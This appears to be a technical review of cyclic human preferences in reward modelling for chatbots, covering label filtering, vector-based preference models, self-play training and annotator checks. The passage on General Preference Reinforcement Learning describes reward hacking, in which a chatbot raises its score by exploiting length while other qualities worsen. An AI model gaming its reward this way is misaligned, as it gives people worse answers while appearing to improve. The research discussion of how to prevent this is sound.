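Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume that most cycles are random errors. They support this with a simulation in which 85% of the choices their method dropped were errors, compared with 20% of all choices. But every simulated judge had a true ranking and made independent errors, so random errors could be the only source of cycles. They also argue that cycles come largely from uncertainty, because reversing conflicting choices worked badly. But reversing them scored only 0.6 points below leaving the cycles in, which is less than the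 variation between runs.

One of their judge prompts could produce cycles even if the judge makes no errors. It lists five criteria, with weights of 30% for accuracy, 25% for following the requested format, and 45% for the other three together. Suppose three responses rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on format; and C, A, B on each of the other criteria. A judge that picks a winner on each criterion and adds up the weights will choose A over B with 75% of the weight, B over C with 55%, and C over A with 70%. Nobody knows whether the judge applied the prompt this way, but repeating the same comparisons would show whether the same cycles recur.

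### Filtering with another reward model

Liu, Zeng and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline doesn't search for cycles. It looks for labels that conflict with other evidence, in two stages.

In the first stage, human annotators check a small set of pairs, using search engines and LLMs where necessary. LLM judges then label more pairs after seeing up to eight similar human-checked examples. The researchers train a reward model on the results, find the human-checked pairs it gets wrong, and collect more pairs like them. They repeat this eight times.

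The second stage handles tens of millions of pairs automatically. It uses the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" model trained only on human-checked labels. The main filter keeps a label if the gold model agrees with it and either the other reward model or the LLM judges do too. The researchers also tried training on rejected labels after reversing them.

The labels that pass this filter cannot form a cycle, because the gold model gives each response a single score and every surviving label favours the response with the higher score. The filter therefore breaks a cycle whether it came from a careless annotator, several people with different rankings, or one person with cyclic preferences.

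The filter does seem to improve the data. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and with 92% of those it reversed. When two older reward models did the filtering instead, the figures were 71% and 60%. In an early version of the project, the average benchmark score after eight rounds depended on the data as follows:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by LLMs and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
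| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, with rejected labels reversed and added | 83.0 |

None of these comparisons separates cycles from other bad labels. A mistake about a single pair, with no cycle involved, would fail the same checks. The gains show that human-guided filtering works, but not how much of the benefit came from removing cycles.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues accept that human preferences are often intransitive. They expect cycles when options are nearly tied, when questions are subjective and when annotators in a group disagree, and they use Bradley–Terry as an approximation. They suggest that others could use their data to train models that allow cycles. Labels that all follow the gold model's scores would contain few cycles for such a model to learn from.

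### Giving each response a direction

Other researchers want to preserve cycles. The general preference model, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each response a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the vector is an arrow of length one on a flat surface, so only its angle matters. If x points at angle θ(x) and y at θ(y), then

P(x,y) = σ(sin(θ(y) − θ(x))),

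where σ is the logistic function. A response is more likely to win against any response that lies less than half a turn ahead of it.

Suppose A points at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°. B is 120° ahead of A, C is 120° ahead of B, and A is 120° ahead of C because angles wrap around at 360°. The sine of 120° is about 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with about 70% probability. The loss per pair is 0.35, about half the lowest loss a single score can achieve. Multiplying the sines by a larger number before applying σ would bring the probabilities closer to 100% and the loss closer to zero.

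The model can also represent a ranking. With A at 0°, B at 30° and C at 60°, A beats B and C, and B beats C. The model takes little compute to run, since the network computes one vector per response. An alternative, a network that reads two responses together, has to process every pair separately.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that two dimensions are too few for some common situations. Suppose a fourth answer, D, is better than all three answers in the cycle. D can beat only answers in the half circle ahead of it, but A, B and C are spread around the whole circle, so at least one of them beats D. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary reward:

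P(x,y) = σ(r(x) − r(y) + sin(θ(y) − θ(x))).

If D has a reward of 2 and the others have 0, D beats each of them at least 73% of the time, whatever its angle, because the sine is never below −1. The cycle among A, B and C is unaffected.

Four dimensions can also solve this problem without a separate reward. A four-dimensional construction by Huang and colleagues puts a dominant response above a cycle of any length. They also claim that any fixed number of dimensions will fail for some cycle, but their proof fixes the vectors of the cycle's members in advance.

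### Constructed cycles and ordinary benchmarks

Huang and colleagues constructed cycles to test whether these models can learn them. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each prompt has four responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They chose three responses that each beat one of the others on a different quality, and labelled each pair by the quality that completed the cycle. The fourth response beat all three.

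The models first learned to recognise the best response, which raised their accuracy from 50% to about 75%, and then learned the cycle. The combined model learned faster and finished with higher accuracy than the four-dimensional general preference model. The two-dimensional version failed to learn the cycle. A single score could get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%. The experiment shows that the combined model can represent a cycle alongside a clear winner, but not that any annotator has such preferences, since the researchers themselves chose a different criterion for each pair.

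They also trained the models on ordinary preference data and tested them on RewardBench 2, which mostly asks a model to pick the one good response out of four:

| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General, two dimensions | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General, four dimensions | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Combined, two dimensions and a reward | 57.63% | 70.95% |
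| Combined, four dimensions and a reward | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The general preference model, which can represent cycles, did no better overall than Bradley–Terry. The combined model gained about a percentage point, but small changes to its design affected the score almost as much. For example, the four-dimensional version built on Llama rose from 70.67% to 71.25% when its vectors were allowed to vary in length.

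Huang and colleagues emphasise the benchmark's section on questions with several equally good answers, where the combined model scored 74.51% and Bradley–Terry 73.53%. All the published scores for this section are multiples of 1/102, so the difference is probably one test item. A model that gives each answer a single score can also represent ties, so this section would not reveal an advantage from modelling cycles.

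In principle, the two parts of the combined model separate rankings from cycles. The cyclic part should average to zero for every response, as in HodgeRank. This requires the arrows to cancel out, but in one trained model their average was about (0.13, −0.51), whose length is more than half the maximum. The cyclic part had therefore learned some of the ranking too, so its size is not a reliable measure of how cyclic the data were.

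### Training a chatbot on cyclic preferences

Training a chatbot on cyclic preferences requires a goal other than maximising a score. One option, which Munos and colleagues proposed for language models, is a Nash equilibrium, a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time. For the three bread answers, the equilibrium gives each one a third of the time.

Self-play methods approach it by rewarding responses that beat what the chatbot currently writes. Suppose the chatbot gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each. With the 70% probabilities above, C would beat the chatbot's answers 55% of the time, A 50% and B 45%, so training would shift towards C. Equal scalar rewards would provide no reason to change the mix. In practice, modelling this cycle therefore helps the chatbot choose more evenly among the three answers.

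Huang and colleagues used a self-play method that changes the weights of the two parts over time. With their preferred setting, the weights in the three rounds of training were:

| Round | Weight on the ranking part | Weight on the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

When the preference model was built on Llama, this schedule won 41.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after adjusting for response length. Equal weights won 40.6%, and a schedule that started with only the cyclic part won 38.7%. Huang and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should learn the overall ranking first and the cycles later. But the cyclic part may have been less useful throughout training, which would explain the results equally well.

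Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a general preference model with three pairs of dimensions. They mainly aim to prevent reward hacking, where a chatbot raises its score by exploiting one quality, such as length, while others get worse. For each prompt, the chatbot writes eight responses. The method calculates how well each response does on average against the other seven in each pair of dimensions, rescales the three sets of results so that none dominates, and adds them up with weights that depend on the prompt. If the differences between responses become concentrated in one pair of dimensions, a controller reduces that pair's weight.

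The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The first two rows are self-play methods, and the last two compare ordinary reinforcement learning using Bradley–Terry rewards with Umer and colleagues' method.

| Training method | Size of preference model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 2B | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| SPPO | 8B | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| GPO | 2B | 42.2% | 37.7% |
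| GPO | 8B | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2B | 39.9% | 51.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8B | 41.9% | 56.5% |

After the adjustment for length, the general preference model did worse than Bradley–Terry with both self-play methods. It did better before the adjustment because it led chatbots to write longer responses. The ability to represent cycles therefore can't by itself explain the large gains in the last two rows. Those gains more likely come from rescaling each pair of dimensions separately and from the controller, both of which discourage the chatbot from exploiting length. The chatbot's responses were also the shortest in the comparison.

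Umer and colleagues' method also cancels a balanced cycle. If a group contains one copy each of A, B and C, every answer wins one comparison and loses the other by the same margin, so each answer's average is zero. The chatbot then learns nothing from the group, just as it would if all three answers had the same scalar reward.

Both papers motivate their models by saying that human preferences can be cyclic, and Huang and colleagues cite Tversky's experiment. But the models learn from pooled data and would represent a cycle the same way whatever its cause and however many people produced it. So even a clear improvement on real data would not show that any individual's preferences are cyclic.

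### Keeping a single score and measuring the loss

Developers can also keep a scalar reward and work out which preferences it fails to capture. In earlier theoretical work, Liu, Long and colleagues proved that a score can match every majority preference only if those preferences contain no cycle, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives the stricter condition for matching the choice probabilities exactly.

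When the data violate these conditions but every pair appears equally often, the rewards follow the order of win rates, as in the last section. If the cycles arise because an annotator has one ranking but sometimes errs, this order matches the ranking with enough data, as long as errors are equally likely on every pair and occur less than half the time. The order can be wrong if error rates differ. Suppose an annotator ranks answer A first, B second and C third, and never errs when comparing B with C, but errs 40% of the time when comparing A with B and 45% when comparing A with C. B wins 70% of its comparisons and A only 57.5%, so B gets a higher reward than A.

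If an annotator switches between rankings, the rewards reflect an average of those rankings. If her preferences are cyclic, the rewards can still separate the answers in the cycle from answers that are much better or worse.

The loss can measure how much information a single score per response discards. Suppose an annotator follows the cycle with the same probability on each of the three pairs, and each pair appears equally often. The lowest loss any model could achieve depends on that probability, but the lowest loss with a single score per response is 0.693 whatever the probability is.

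| Probability of following the cycle | Lowest possible loss | Best loss with a single score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 67% | 0.637 | 0.693 | 0.057 |
| 75% | 0.562 | 0.693 | 0.131 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.368 |

A developer who looks only at the reward model's loss can't tell an indifferent annotator from one with strong cyclic preferences. The developer could tell them apart by fitting a more flexible model and comparing the two models' losses on new judgments of the same pairs. If one annotator supplied all the data, the size of the gap between the losses also narrows the possible causes. An annotator who switches between rankings without error can't follow the cycle more than two thirds of the time on all three pairs, so a gap larger than 0.057 would need another explanation.

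This measurement requires no assumption about what causes cycles, and the theorems do not show what causes them. Liu, Long and colleagues assume that each person has a strict ranking, but did not test this on individual annotators.

### Checking the labels before combining them

All of these methods treat labels as evidence of preference, but an annotator may have clicked at random between two equal answers or applied someone else's instructions. The annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, followed written guidelines for each pair instead of giving their own preferences. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. If such guidelines list several criteria without a rule for combining them, an annotator could follow them faithfully and still produce a cycle.

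A project could check each annotator's choices for cycles before it pools the labels, while it still knows who made each choice. As a shortcut, each annotator could judge the three pairs in each of 30 triads twice, for a total of 180 judgments. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per pair that Liu, Zeng and colleagues report, this would cost $18 to $126 per annotator. A team of 20 would make 3,600 judgments, which would take less than two weeks at the 2,000 to 3,000 per week that Liu, Zeng and colleagues' team completed.

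The results would help the project decide how to use each annotator's labels. It could average repeated judgments from annotators who often reverse their answers, record the session for those whose answers change between sessions, and use the labels of those who repeat the same cycles to test a model that can represent cycles. The project can't tell these annotators apart if it pools the labels without recording who made them.
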